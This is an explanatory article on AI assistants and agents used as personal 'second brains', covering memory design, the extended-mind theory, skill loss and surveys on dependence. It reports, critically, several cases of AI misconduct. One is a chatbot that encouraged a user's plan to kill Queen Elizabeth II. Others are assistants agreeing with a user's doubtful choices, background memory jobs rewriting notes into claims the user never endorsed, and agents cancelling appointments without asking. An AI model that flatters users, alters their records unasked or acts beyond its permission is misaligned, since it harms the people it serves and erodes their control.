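# AI assistants as a second brain: over-reliance, attention and human judgement

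## What an AI second brain is and how it works

A second brain is an external system that stores a person's notes, plans and commitments and helps the person find them when needed. It can be a paper diary or a folder of text files. People increasingly use AI assistants for this, which are systems built on a language model that answer requests. Some assistants also act on their own, for example on email or a calendar, and these are usually called agents.

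A second brain is a tool for cognitive offloading, which is what psychologists call using an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task requires. A shopping list offloads a little remembering, while an agent that reads the week's email and proposes what to do on Monday also offloads some reading and choosing.

In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined the memex, a machine that would store one person's documents and the "associative trails" between them, so that the owner could return to an old line of thought by following its links. He never built it, but note-taking apps later put something similar on ordinary computers. Obsidian, for instance, keeps notes as text files, lets the user link them and draws a map of the links. The user still had to file each note, add the links and correct whatever had gone out of date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *LLM Wiki* (2026)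 that people abandon such collections because the work of maintaining them grows faster than their value. He proposes giving that work to a language model.

### Karpathy's LLM Wiki

Karpathy published the proposal on April 4, 2026 as an "idea file", a page of general instructions that readers paste into their own agent, which then works out the details with them. (An LLM is a large language model, and a wiki is a set of linked pages, as in Wikipedia.)

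He contrasts it with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the common way to ask questions about one's own documents. The user uploads files, and for each question the software searches them for passages that look relevant and passes these to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Google's NotebookLM and file uploads in ChatGPT work like this. Nothing accumulates between questions, so if someone repeats a question that draws on five documents, the software has to search for the same fragments again.

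The wiki moves that work from the moment of asking to the moment of filing. It has three layers:

- The raw sources are the articles, papers, images and data files that the user has collected. The model reads them and never changes them.
- The wiki proper consists of pages that the model writes: summaries, pages on particular people or topics, comparisons, an overview.
- The schema is a file of rules on how to structure the pages and what steps to follow when working on them. User and model revise it together as they find out what works.

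Karpathy describes three operations on the wiki, called ingest, query and lint. Someone who keeps a wiki on their own health, one of the uses he lists, might ingest a dentist's letter recommending a crown. The model reads the letter, discusses the main points with the user, writes a summary page, updates the index, revises related pages and adds a line to a running log. It also flags the conflict if an earlier letter advised against a crown. The model may create or update 10 to 15 pages for a single source. To answer a query, it consults the index, opens the relevant pages and writes an answer with citations. A good answer can be saved as a new page. Lint is a programmers' word for an automatic check of code for likely mistakes. In the wiki, the model checks for contradictions, claims that newer sources have made out of date, pages that nothing links to, and gaps that a web search might fill.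 With about a hundred sources and hundreds of pages, Karpathy finds that the index works well enough without a search engine.

The user rarely writes any of these pages. Karpathy keeps the agent open on one side of the screen and Obsidian on the other, and watches the edits appear. He prefers to add sources one at a time, reading the summaries, checking the updates and telling the model what to emphasise, though he says others can add many at once with less supervision. Some people supervise much less. distorx, a commenter on Karpathy's page, keeps about 7,500 notes on a network of servers. Scheduled programs add new material, and distorx reports that the collection stays current with no manual work.

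Karpathy puts the effort of maintenance at "near zero". That seems fair for the bookkeeping, but it leaves out the reading he does to check each source, which is the easiest part for a busy user to skip. Checking also matters more with a wiki than with RAG, which goes back to the original wording for each answer. A wiki answer usually relies on a page the model wrote earlier, and a mistake in that page can carry over into later ones.

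### How a personal agent works

Unlike a wiki of this kind, a personal agent keeps running when its owner isn't using it. OpenClaw, free software by the developer Peter Steinberger, is a well-documented example. It came out in late January 2026, and by May it had 373,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, according to the reference page *OpenClaw*. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, contrasts a chatbot that loses track of the user as soon as the browser tab closes with OpenClaw, which has its own workspace, files and memory and runs whether or not anyone is talking to it. The program runs on the user's computer, uses whichever language model the user has chosen, and exchanges messages with the user through an ordinary app such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

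What OpenClaw can do depends on what the user connects to it. MacStories' *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* (2026) describes about a week of use, in which the reviewer gave it access to Gmail, the note-taking app Notion, the to-do list Todoist, a music player and the lights at home. The agent can also run commands on the computer, so it can write small programs for itself. The reviewer asked it to take over a chore from a paid automation service, and after five minutes of back and forth it had set up a job that checks a newsletter's feed every few hours and creates a new Todoist project when an issue appears.

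A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The agent therefore needs persistent memory, which is information about the user that an assistant keeps and reuses across sessions. OpenClaw stores this memory in plain text files that the user can open and edit. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, one file holds the user's stable preferences, another holds lasting facts and decisions, and the agent normally loads both when a session starts. Daily observations go into dated notes. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the software prompts the agent to save anything important, then replaces the conversation with a summary.

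A scheduled background job, which the developers call dreaming, selects daily notes for the long-term file. It favours the most useful notes, measured by how often and for how many different queries the agent has recalled them. Material from web pages or from strangers in a group chat can never qualify this way, however often it comes up. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* justifies this rule as a defence against planted instructions.

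To find a note again, the agent runs a search that scores each one roughly as follows:

score = relevance × (1/2)^(age in days / 30) × importance

Relevance combines similarity of meaning with matching words, and importance comes from a rating of 1 to 10 that the model may attach when it writes the note. The recency term halves every 30 days, so a note from 90 days ago carries an eighth of the weight of an equally relevant one from today. This is sensible for most facts, but it would work poorly for a dental appointment made three months ahead, because the note would have lost most of its weight by the day of the appointment.

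Keeping appointments requires prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right later time. OpenClaw's developers keep it separate from the memory for facts. They cite TriggerBench, a benchmark in which models became much worse at recalling intentions as the text in front of them got longer, even though their recall of facts stayed near perfect. OpenClaw's *Standing intents* describes three ways to handle these intentions. A request tied to a time ("remind me Friday at 9 AM") becomes a scheduled task. A request tied to an event, such as asking about a backup plan when a colleague mentions a product launch, becomes a database entry, and the software checks each incoming message against the entry's keywords. A vague aspiration stays in a text file with a review date.

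The keyword comparison doesn't use a language model, so it is dependable but rather literal. An entry with the trigger "toothache" will not fire when the user writes that a molar hurts. To prevent nagging, an entry by default fires at most three times, no more than once in 24 hours, and expires after 90 days.

The agent can also message its owner unprompted. A standard setup creates a job named Proactive check. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that the job runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider sets a different interval. On each run, the agent checks its checklist and either messages the owner or ends the run silently. The owner can limit the job to certain hours, rewrite it or delete it. A morning briefing is another scheduled job. The MacStories reviewer received one every day, drawn from the calendar, Notion and Todoist, with an audio version.

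### What mainstream assistants now offer

By December 2026 the big consumer assistants had many of the same parts as OpenClaw, which the MacStories reviewer called a "tinkerer's laboratory". ChatGPT's persistent memory used to depend on a list of saved memories, which tended to go stale. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, also called dreaming, that goes through past chats and updates what ChatGPT has stored about the user. The coding agents Codex (OpenAI) and Claude Code (Anthropic) also keep memory files, which OpenClaw can import.

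ChatGPT began offering daily briefings in September 2025 with a feature called Pulse. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Fidji Simo presented it as a way to give everyone the kind of personal assistant that the wealthy have long had. OpenAI has since merged Pulse into scheduled tasks. Users can set these for the morning, afternoon or evening, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*. Since August 2026, free users have been able to keep three such tasks active, each running at most once a day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Plus and Pro subscribers can also have a task start whenever a new Gmail message arrives.

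Google's Gemini app has a similar feature, Daily Brief, which gives users a daily digest of their tasks, emails and other information. Google announced it in May 2026 and made it free in the United States in September, as Li (2026) reported in *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*. In November, Google also made Tasks in Gemini, which does things on the user's behalf, free in six countries, as Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you*.

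OpenAI's nearest equivalent to OpenClaw is the dot, an always-on agent launched on September 29, 2026. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). From late October, some American users could receive unprompted texts from their dot, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and promised in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that the dots would "find ways to help before you ask".

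### One appointment, from storing to acting

Suppose that in March Anna books a dentist's appointment for 3 p.m. on a Thursday in June, and two days before the appointment a colleague invites her to a meeting at the same time. Getting from the booking to the final outcome involves seven functions that different kinds of aid could take over: storing, retrieving, reminding, ranking, interpreting, deciding and acting.

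A notebook stores the appointment once Anna has written it down, while an agent can take it from a voice message or the dentist's confirmation email. To retrieve it from the notebook, Anna has to think of looking and then find the page. With an agent, she can ask in any words that come to mind. The notebook also can't remind her, so it is no use if she doesn't open it on Thursday.

Reminding someone requires a clock, so any phone calendar can do it. OpenClaw does it with a single scheduled task. In the example in OpenClaw's instructions, the task wakes the agent at a set time and then deletes itself. A plain calendar does little more than remind, although it also shows overlapping entries side by side.

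On Thursday morning, the dentist is one of perhaps a dozen items for Anna's briefing, and the assistant has to decide which comes first. NVIDIA has published a recipe for an agent that does this kind of ranking. In its example, an urgent form about expense policy stays visible but ranks below a less urgent request that relates to a priority the user has stated. The model assesses how the request relates to the priority, while fixed code enforces the order and limits how many items each tier can hold. The user can move an item to another tier, and later runs apply the correction.

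To interpret the clash, an agent also needs to know whether the meeting is a weekly one that Anna often skips, whether the dentist is likely to have another opening before autumn, and whether the tooth hurts. The answers may be scattered across her email, her calendar and the agent's memory files, and some may exist only in her head. OpenAI advertises this sort of help with the example of a dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts.

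Deciding means choosing which appointment to move or cancel. Anna may make that choice herself or give the agent a general rule, such as putting health before internal meetings. In practice, interpreting and deciding are hard to separate. If the morning briefing reads "Your dentist's appointment conflicts with the budget meeting. Shall I ask the dentist for a new date?", the agent has already made most of the decision, and Anna only has to tap to approve it.

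Finally, the assistant acts by writing to the colleague or the dentist and changing the calendar. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT has been able to update events in Apple's iCloud calendar since October 2026, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among a dot's tasks. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. How strictly such a safeguard is enforced depends on where it is set. OpenClaw's developers warn that a line in a memory file about needing permission only gives the model context and does not enforce the rule, and they direct users who want a hard limit to the approval settings.

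Errors are also harder to correct towards the end of this sequence. If the agent stores the wrong hour, Anna can still catch the mistake by checking the dentist's email. If it wrongly cancels the appointment, someone else may have the slot by the time she notices.

### Reliance, over-reliance and dependence

Reliance means using an assistant's output or action in place of one's own memory, decision or work. The term is neutral. Anna relies on her phone when she stops trying to remember the date in June, and that is probably a sensible choice.

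Over-reliance means relying on an assistant more than is justified, given its reliability, the stakes and the skills the user may lose. To illustrate the first two, suppose an assistant gets one appointment in 200 wrong, checking an entry takes ten seconds and always reveals a mistake, and Anna loses an hour if she misses a cleaning. If she doesn't check the entry, she loses 18 seconds on average (3,600 divided by 200), so checking is worthwhile. With one error in 1,000, the average loss falls to under four seconds, and she may as well trust the assistant. But for an operation that she would give a hundred hours not to miss, the average loss is six minutes even with the better assistant, so she should check. This calculation leaves out lost skills, which are harder to measure. If Anna never plans a week herself, she may get worse at it.

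A person is dependent on an assistant when losing it would seriously disrupt what they can do. Dependence and over-reliance can each occur without the other. Someone with a severe memory impairment may be unable to keep appointments without an assistant and still rely on it exactly as much as its reliability warrants. A new user who lets an agent answer an employer's emails in its first week, without reading them, is over-relying on it but could go back to doing the job alone the next day.

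## Theories of external memory and over-reliance

Whether Anna loses anything when she stops remembering her own appointments depends on whether she is tested alone or with her assistant. Alone, she may do worse than she did a year ago, but she and the assistant together probably do better. *The extended mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives the best-known argument for treating a person and an aid as one system.

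### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in one's head but about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to see whether a shape fits at all. Clark and Chalmers argue that everyone would call the same rotation thinking if a brain implant did it, and that whether it happens inside the skull makes no difference in principle. They count something outside the head as part of the cognitive process if it does a job that would count as cognitive inside the head.

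Clark and Chalmers then apply this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think the same holds for Otto, because the notebook entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside their heads differs.

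An obvious objection is that a notebook is easy to lose and useless in the dark. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga sleeps and sometimes drinks too much, and nobody concludes that her beliefs come and go. They do set limits, though. Otto's case is clear because it has four features:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
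- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers give criteria for when information in an external aid counts as a person's beliefs. One is that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, but they call this requirement arguable, since people may also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. The fewer of the criteria an aid meets, the less clearly its contents count as beliefs. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail these criteria for most people, but thought that some files on a person's own computer might qualify.

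Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two early critics, objected that an aid can help cause a thought without being part of the thinking, as when a mathematician uses a pencil to do a sum. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) treats that dispute as still open, but argues that even if an aid only supports someone's reasoning, whoever cuts it off needs a justification in proportion to what the person loses.

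### Testing the conditions on an AI assistant

An agent that Anna reaches through a messaging app is about as constant as Otto's notebook if she consults it before she books things. Unlike paper, it depends on a company, so an outage or a lapsed subscription would cut her off. By Clark and Chalmers's standard, however, an occasional interruption doesn't disqualify it.

Anna can ask in her own words, but access still depends on the software finding the right passage. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy by searching 58 of his publications. It could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when they divided the texts into paragraphs, but when they divided them into whole sections, the search missed every passage about Lolo and the chatbot failed to recognise that Clark had a cat. Clark and Chalmers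 would hesitate to credit someone with a belief if she struggled to retrieve it and did not always succeed. An assistant comes close to this case if it finds the dentist's letter for one wording of a question but misses it for another.

Automatic endorsement is a harder condition for AI assistants to meet. Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, but people have good reason to check a language model, which can give wrong answers that sound confident. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model used well fails this condition and is "consulted, not extended". If this is right, the assistants that best qualify as parts of their users' minds are the ones whose users check them least.

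Their argument is convincing for opinions and summaries, but a second brain also returns information that users entered themselves. When a scheduled task returns a time that Anna typed in, she has about as much reason to trust it as Otto has to trust his own notes. When the agent adds that she probably isn't needed at the budget meeting, she should consider whether that is right. One assistant can therefore meet the condition for some items but not others.

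An assistant that rewrites its notes differs most from a notebook on past endorsement. Otto put every line in his notebook himself, whereas background jobs in OpenClaw and ChatGPT select or revise what is kept. Suppose Anna mentions that mornings are difficult this month, and the model records that she doesn't take morning appointments, a claim she never endorsed. If the notes hold some of her beliefs, as in the case of Twin Otto, the edit may have changed what she believes without her noticing. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had tampered with, and leave the question open.

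If Anna read every update, as Karpathy does with his wiki, she would meet the condition again. Reading would not help with a new opinion, because she could not have endorsed it before the model produced it. If she accepts the opinion, she is taking advice, as she would from a colleague.

Who starts the search may also matter. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy itself, as opposed to its user, isn't an extended system, partly because a separate app triggers every search of the store, while Otto opens his notebook when he chooses. A similar doubt arises when an agent messages Anna unprompted, since she didn't look anything up. But that can't settle the question, because ordinary memories also come to mind without a deliberate search.

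### Part of the mind or a second agent?

According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark still argues, in a 2025 article, that generative AI can in principle be part of a person's extended cognition. He adds that this requires extended cognitive hygiene, meaning critical habits that ensure that what people delegate improves their own thinking instead of degrading it. This partly answers the worry about automatic endorsement, since users can be selective about what they come to trust.

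In *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, Pillay (2026) quotes Clark's practical reason for still regarding a tool like AI as part of ourselves. People who do so will feel they have a stake in how well it works, and won't treat it merely as a place to dump tasks. Clark also concedes that "it's not quite a person, but it certainly isn't a notebook", and his closest comparisons are a long-term couple, a think tank and a sports team.

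All three comparisons involve other people, which is roughly what critics of the notebook comparison have in mind. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that a chatbot is both a cognitive artefact, like a notebook, and a "quasi-Other", a conversation partner with whom the user works out what to believe. A notebook can pass on a mistake, but a conversation partner can also agree with it, and agreement from someone else feels like evidence. Osler's extreme case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told his Replika chatbot about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It encouraged him, and he later went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. In a milder case, Anna might tell her assistant that she is too busy for the dentist, and it might reply that waiting until July would be fine.

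Osler treats extension as a matter of degree. Following the philosopher Richard Heersmink, she considers factors such as how much information passes between person and aid, how long the connection lasts, how much the person trusts the aid and how closely it fits that person. Otto's notebook ranks high on these measures, while a metro map used during a few days' visit to a city ranks low. An assistant with persistent memory would rank high on most of them, whether or not it resembles a person.

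So the two descriptions can both be true. Clark and Chalmers allowed that another person, such as a spouse, a secretary or a waiter who knows one's favourite meals, could hold some of one's beliefs. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) propose a category between what a person creates under their own direction and what an extended process produces. An email that Anna begins and her assistant completes might belong there. For over-reliance, the label matters less than the kinds of error the user has to watch for, which with a conversational assistant include being talked into something.

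### Transactive memory

Transactive memory, a term from the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues, describes how people share the work of remembering. Each member of a group remembers some things and also remembers who knows the rest. One partner in a couple may keep track of birthdays and the other of when the car needs servicing, and each knows to ask the other. Osler notes that couples who recall an event together also fill in details and correct each other, though one can mislead the other.

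Anna can treat her assistant as such a partner. She can then forget the date of her dentist appointment in June, as long as she knows that the assistant has it. The arrangement fails if she mentions the appointment in a chat that the assistant doesn't read and assumes that the assistant is taking care of it. A human partner might notice the gap and ask who is dealing with the dentist. The arrangement also fails if the assistant merges or drops a note in the background, because Anna then has an outdated idea of where her information is. A paper diary has its own faults, but its owner usually knows what she has written in it.

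### How people choose what to offload

In their 2016 review of cognitive offloading, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert explain the choice to use an aid through metacognition, a person's judgement of their own memory, knowledge and reasoning. Someone deciding whether to set a reminder relies on their beliefs about how likely they are to remember without one, how well the reminder would work, and how much effort each option takes. These beliefs may be wrong, so two people with equally good memories can offload very different amounts.

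According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of the review, offloading improves performance on the task at hand but reduces unaided memory and skill for whatever the person offloads, and people often decide whether to offload based on inaccurate beliefs. An underconfident person sets reminders she doesn't need, while an overconfident one misses appointments because she didn't set a reminder.

Experience should correct people's beliefs about their own memory and an aid's reliability, but heavy use of the aid removes some of the evidence. If Anna has had a reminder for every appointment this year, she has little idea how many she would have kept without reminders. She also can't count the assistant's mistakes that she never discovers. Experiments on reminders and search engines have examined parts of this account. The account was not designed for an assistant that decides what to store and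 when to interrupt, where the user may not make a separate choice about each item.

### Danaher on skill and autonomy

People who judge their own memory accurately must still decide which abilities are worth keeping. The philosopher John Danaher takes up that question in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), written when the leading examples were Siri, Cortana and Google Assistant. He assesses several objections to using such assistants and finds none of them decisive.

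Nicholas Carr argues that reliance on automation weakens the mind. He was answering Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people become able to do more things without thinking, which saves their thought for decisive moments. Carr doubts that people who save effort will retain the ability to think about anything more important. He cites an experiment by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues that used a puzzle about ferrying missionaries across a river. People who got on-screen hints solved it faster at first, but those without hints later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better eight months afterwards.

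Danaher grants that an unused skill probably declines, but asks whether the skill was worth having. His example is budgeting, which he is bad at and finds extremely boring. His bank's software now sorts his spending and suggests savings, so he no longer tries to keep track in his head. He has presumably become even worse at budgeting, but he saves more money every month.

Danaher separates the instrumental value of a task, which lies in its result, from its intrinsic value, which lies in doing it. When the value is mainly in the result and the person is unlikely to lose the aid, a decline in their own ability may not matter. When someone values the activity itself, or could easily lose the aid, Danaher advises them to maintain their ability. He also points to a benefit that Carr leaves out. Shortage of money or time takes up people's attention and makes other thinking harder, and an assistant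 could reduce some of that demand on their attention.

Personal organisation includes tasks that are valuable only for their result, such as remembering which day to put the bins out, and tasks that may be partly worth doing for their own sake, such as planning a free weekend. Danaher applies this distinction to messages to a partner. If a woman wants to know that her partner has arrived safely, an automatic text is enough. But an affectionate message may matter to her because he was thinking of her when he sent it, and a scheduled text would lose that.

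On autonomy, Danaher sees two threats. An assistant can weaken the link between what a person chooses to do and what happens, so that the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can hardly take credit for the vacuuming. It can also shape the choices themselves. He examines this second danger with three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz:

- **Reasons.** The person must have a rationale that they understand. A recommendation from an opaque system can still satisfy this if the person has a sensible reason for deferring to it, though less so once deference becomes automatic.
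- **Options.** The person needs an adequate range of worthwhile options. Here an assistant may help, by cutting an unmanageable list down to a few that suit the user.
- **Independence.** The choice must be free of coercion and manipulation. This worries Danaher most, because companies with their own aims build the assistants, and the software can keep adjusting how it presents options in response to the user's past behaviour. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this hypernudging.

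Even so, he thinks that hypernudging differs only in degree from ordinary nudging, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a canteen. He doubts that technology companies have more power over people's choices than churches and governments had in the past, and points out that users can ignore an assistant or stop using it. He adds that people already do much from habit, including telling a partner "I love you", so acting without thinking can't be objectionable in itself.

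His reassurance is weaker for the agents of 2026 because he assumed that assistants mostly made recommendations and people then chose among them. An agent that asks Anna whether it should move her dentist appointment has reduced her choice to yes or no, and one with permission to resolve clashes moves it without asking. She may have had good reasons to give that permission, but she gave it before she knew about this clash. A company can also change an assistant's behaviour in an afternoon, much faster than habits change.

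### A rule for handing over a task

Much of this fits into a simple rule. It makes sense to hand a task over when

v(q − p) > c

Here v is the value of success, p is the chance of success without the aid, q is the chance with it, and c is what the person gives up by using it, including money, time spent setting up and checking, and any enjoyment or meaning they would have found in the task. The figures that follow are illustrative.

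Anna has 20 small commitments a week, each worth 10 points to her. She keeps 85% of them on her own and 97% with the assistant. The gain is 20 × 10 × (0.97 − 0.85), or 24 points a week. If the drawbacks of using the assistant add up to less than that, she should use it.

Suppose she also has a visa interview worth 1,000 points. Because she thinks about it all week, she has a 99% chance of getting there on her own, compared with 97% if she relies on the assistant. Delegating the interview therefore changes her expected result by 1,000 × (0.97 − 0.99), a loss of 20 points, even if the assistant is free. If she delegates everything that week, her total gain is 4 points, so she does far better by delegating the small commitments and keeping the interview to herself. She couldn't tell this from the assistant's overall success rate, because 20 of the 21 commitments are small.

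Poor metacognition distorts the calculation. If Anna thinks she would keep only 75% of the small commitments unaided, she expects a gain of 44 points. If the downsides amount to 30 points, she would carry on, believing that she gains 14 points a week when she actually loses 6.

#### Lost skill

Suppose that after a year without practice Anna could keep only 60% of her small commitments by herself. Her results don't suffer while the assistant works. They suffer when she loses it, so the rule needs two more quantities: r, the share of weeks in which the aid is unavailable, and d, her success rate after disuse. She should then hand the task over when

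v[(1 − r)(q − p) − r(p − d)] > c

If the assistant is unavailable one week in 50, her average gain falls from 24 points to about 22.5. The gain would disappear only if she were without it nearly one week in three. So a large loss of skill doesn't necessarily make reliance excessive, which is Danaher's point about his budget. That conclusion would change if outages tended to come in her busiest weeks, or if planning her own time also taught her something she needs elsewhere, such as how long her work takes.

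It is also uncertain how far such abilities decline. Gilbert, who co-wrote the 2016 review, told Pillay that technology changes people's incentives more than their basic abilities. He argues that maps removed the reason to memorise routes, but that people can still do it. If he is right, Anna might regain her abilities quickly once she had to manage alone.

In this calculation, p has to be the success rate Anna would have had if she had kept practising. If she used her current 60% instead, the assistant would seem to be worth 74 points a week, about three times its original benefit, although it hadn't improved. People who have become dependent on an aid can easily overrate it in this way.

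Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest tracking the decline by testing people periodically without AI and dividing the change in their score by the time elapsed. By that measure, Anna's fall from 85% to 60% over 50 weeks is half a percentage point a week. They also propose that nobody should improve the joint performance of person and AI if doing so reduces what the person can do unaided.

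That standard is too strict for most of personal organisation, since it would forbid an arrangement that leaves Anna better off. It makes more sense for the skills she needs to notice the assistant's mistakes. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures in a computer simulation without human participants. The simulation assumes that skill declines, so it can't show how often this happens.

#### Silent errors

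A person can also rely too much on an assistant without having lost any skill. In the visa interview example, suppose the assistant handles 97% of such appointments correctly. If it reports every failure in time, and Anna then gets to the interview with her usual 99% reliability, together they succeed 99.97% of the time, and using the assistant gains her 9.7 points before costs. If it makes the same errors but reports none of them, they succeed only 97% of the time and she loses 20 points.

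Anna could get the same protection by also remembering the interview herself, as long as her lapses and the assistant's were independent. But people hand things over so that they can stop thinking about them. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he trusts it automatically, and that trust also means he doesn't make the check that would catch a wrong entry.

The rule works best for storing and reminding, where success is easy to check because Anna either turned up or she didn't. For ranking and deciding, nobody can estimate q without first saying what the right choice was, which depends on what Anna wants. Steven Shaw, whose Tri-System Theory with Gideon Nave adds AI to intuition and deliberation as a third system of thought, told Pillay that some things have no right answer and people can only decide them for themselves. If an assistant's suggestions gradually change what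 Anna wants, its choices will look more and more successful by her own standards. The rule can't detect that change, so she would still need to ask Danaher's questions about reasons, options and manipulation when making these decisions.

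## What users report: surveys, interviews and personal accounts

Users know what they want from an assistant and roughly what they do with it. They know less about how it affects their memory and judgement, and regular use tends to hide those effects. Surveys and interviews are therefore better evidence of wishes and habits than of harm. Unlike most experiments, they can also cover people's own calendars and unfinished projects.

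### What Claude users hope for and fear

The largest collection of interviews is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. During one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed about AI by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked everyone the same core questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Claude then sorted the transcripts into categories.

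One question was what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude assigned each person to one category based on what they wanted most, and 13.5%, or roughly 10,900 people, were assigned to life management. This category covers managing schedules, reducing mental burden and supporting executive function (the ability to plan, start and follow through on things). It came third, after doing better at work (18.8%) and personal transformation (13.7%). A manager in Denmark hoped that an AI that took over the mental load would give back "undivided attention". An American entrepreneur wanted an assistant like one the head of a big bank might hire, who would notice problems and fix them early. OpenAI now promises something similar for its dots.

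It is harder to tell whether these people got what they wanted. Across all respondents, 81% said AI had taken at least a step towards their vision. But Anthropic sorted those steps into groups such as productivity, learning and emotional support, and none corresponds to life management.

The interviewer also asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against what people valued. In reply, 16.3% mentioned cognitive atrophy, which includes losing skills through over-reliance and becoming intellectually passive. More people mentioned unreliability (26.7%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Each person could raise several concerns. The question was about how AI might develop, so people could mention atrophy without having noticed it in themselves.

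Anthropic therefore also went through each full interview and separated what people had seen first-hand from what they only expected. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all respondents.

| Benefit or harm | Mentioned it | Had seen it | Expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33 | 30 | 3 |
| Cognitive atrophy | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Better decisions | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| Decisions harmed by unreliable answers | 37 | 29 | 8 |
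| Time saved | 50 | 37 | 13 |
| Time lost, or saved only in appearance | 18 | 17 | 1 |

Almost everyone who complained of losing time had seen it happen, for example through having to check the output or an employer coming to expect more. Only about half of those who raised atrophy had seen it. A gradual loss of ability is harder to notice than a wasted afternoon, particularly while the assistant makes up for it. Atrophy may be fairly rare so far, or people may be bad at seeing it in themselves, and we can't tell which from the interviews.

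The 8% figure for first-hand experience includes people who had seen atrophy in others as well as in themselves. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to have witnessed it, presumably in their students. Among people in skilled trades, 45% had experienced learning benefits and only 4% had seen atrophy. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most when people learn by choice, and that students in institutions are more likely to use it as a shortcut. Personal admin is mostly work that people would rather not do, so in this respect it may be closer to homework than to voluntary study.

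The results are also skewed towards the benefits, because the respondents were active users who had found Claude worth keeping and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns. People who had given up on Claude because it kept making mistakes, or because they felt they relied on it too much, were unlikely to take part. The interviews took place before OpenClaw became widely known, so they are weak evidence about agents that keep running on their own.

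### Why worry is a poor measure of dependence

Anthropic (2026) has also surveyed the general public, including people who never use AI. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for a series called the Anthropic Public Record. Respondents went through a list of 20 possible harms, and 56% were at least somewhat worried about cognitive dependency, meaning that AI leaves people unable to think for themselves. Job loss was the only harm that worried more respondents (64%).

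This figure is more than three times the 16.3% from the interviews, but the two aren't comparable. The survey presented the idea to people and counted even mild worry, while the Claude users had to bring it up themselves.

The survey also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow, which is close to the definition of dependence used here. Worried respondents were less likely to expect significant disruption (roughly a fifth) than unworried ones (roughly a third).

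In a group of 1,000 Americans with exactly these proportions, 112 of the 560 who worry would be significantly disrupted, as would about 147 of the 440 who don't. Someone who used worry to identify the dependent people would miss about 147 of the 259 and wrongly pick out 448 others. Choosing people at random would work better, since 26% of the whole group would be disrupted but only 20% of those who worry.

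The main reason is probably that people who use AI least worry most about dependency. In the US, 62% of people who never use AI at work worried about it, compared with 46% of those who use AI there every day. Someone who has never used a chatbot can be very worried about dependency but would lose nothing in an outage. Many worried people may also be thinking of others, such as their children. Anthropic calls dependency a mostly anticipatory fear, which fits these figures.

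The fear may still be justified. Regular use may reassure people because they see that they can still think, or because they stop noticing what they no longer do. People who were already worried may also have avoided AI assistants. A one-time survey can't distinguish these explanations. That would require interviewing the same people repeatedly.

The disruption question asks for a forecast, which may be wrong. Anna might expect a terrible week without her agent but cope by Wednesday, or expect no trouble because she has forgotten how much the agent does. Disruption also isn't evidence of over-reliance. Losing email for a day would disrupt most offices, but few people would conclude that staff should use it less.

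### Which tasks people would hand over

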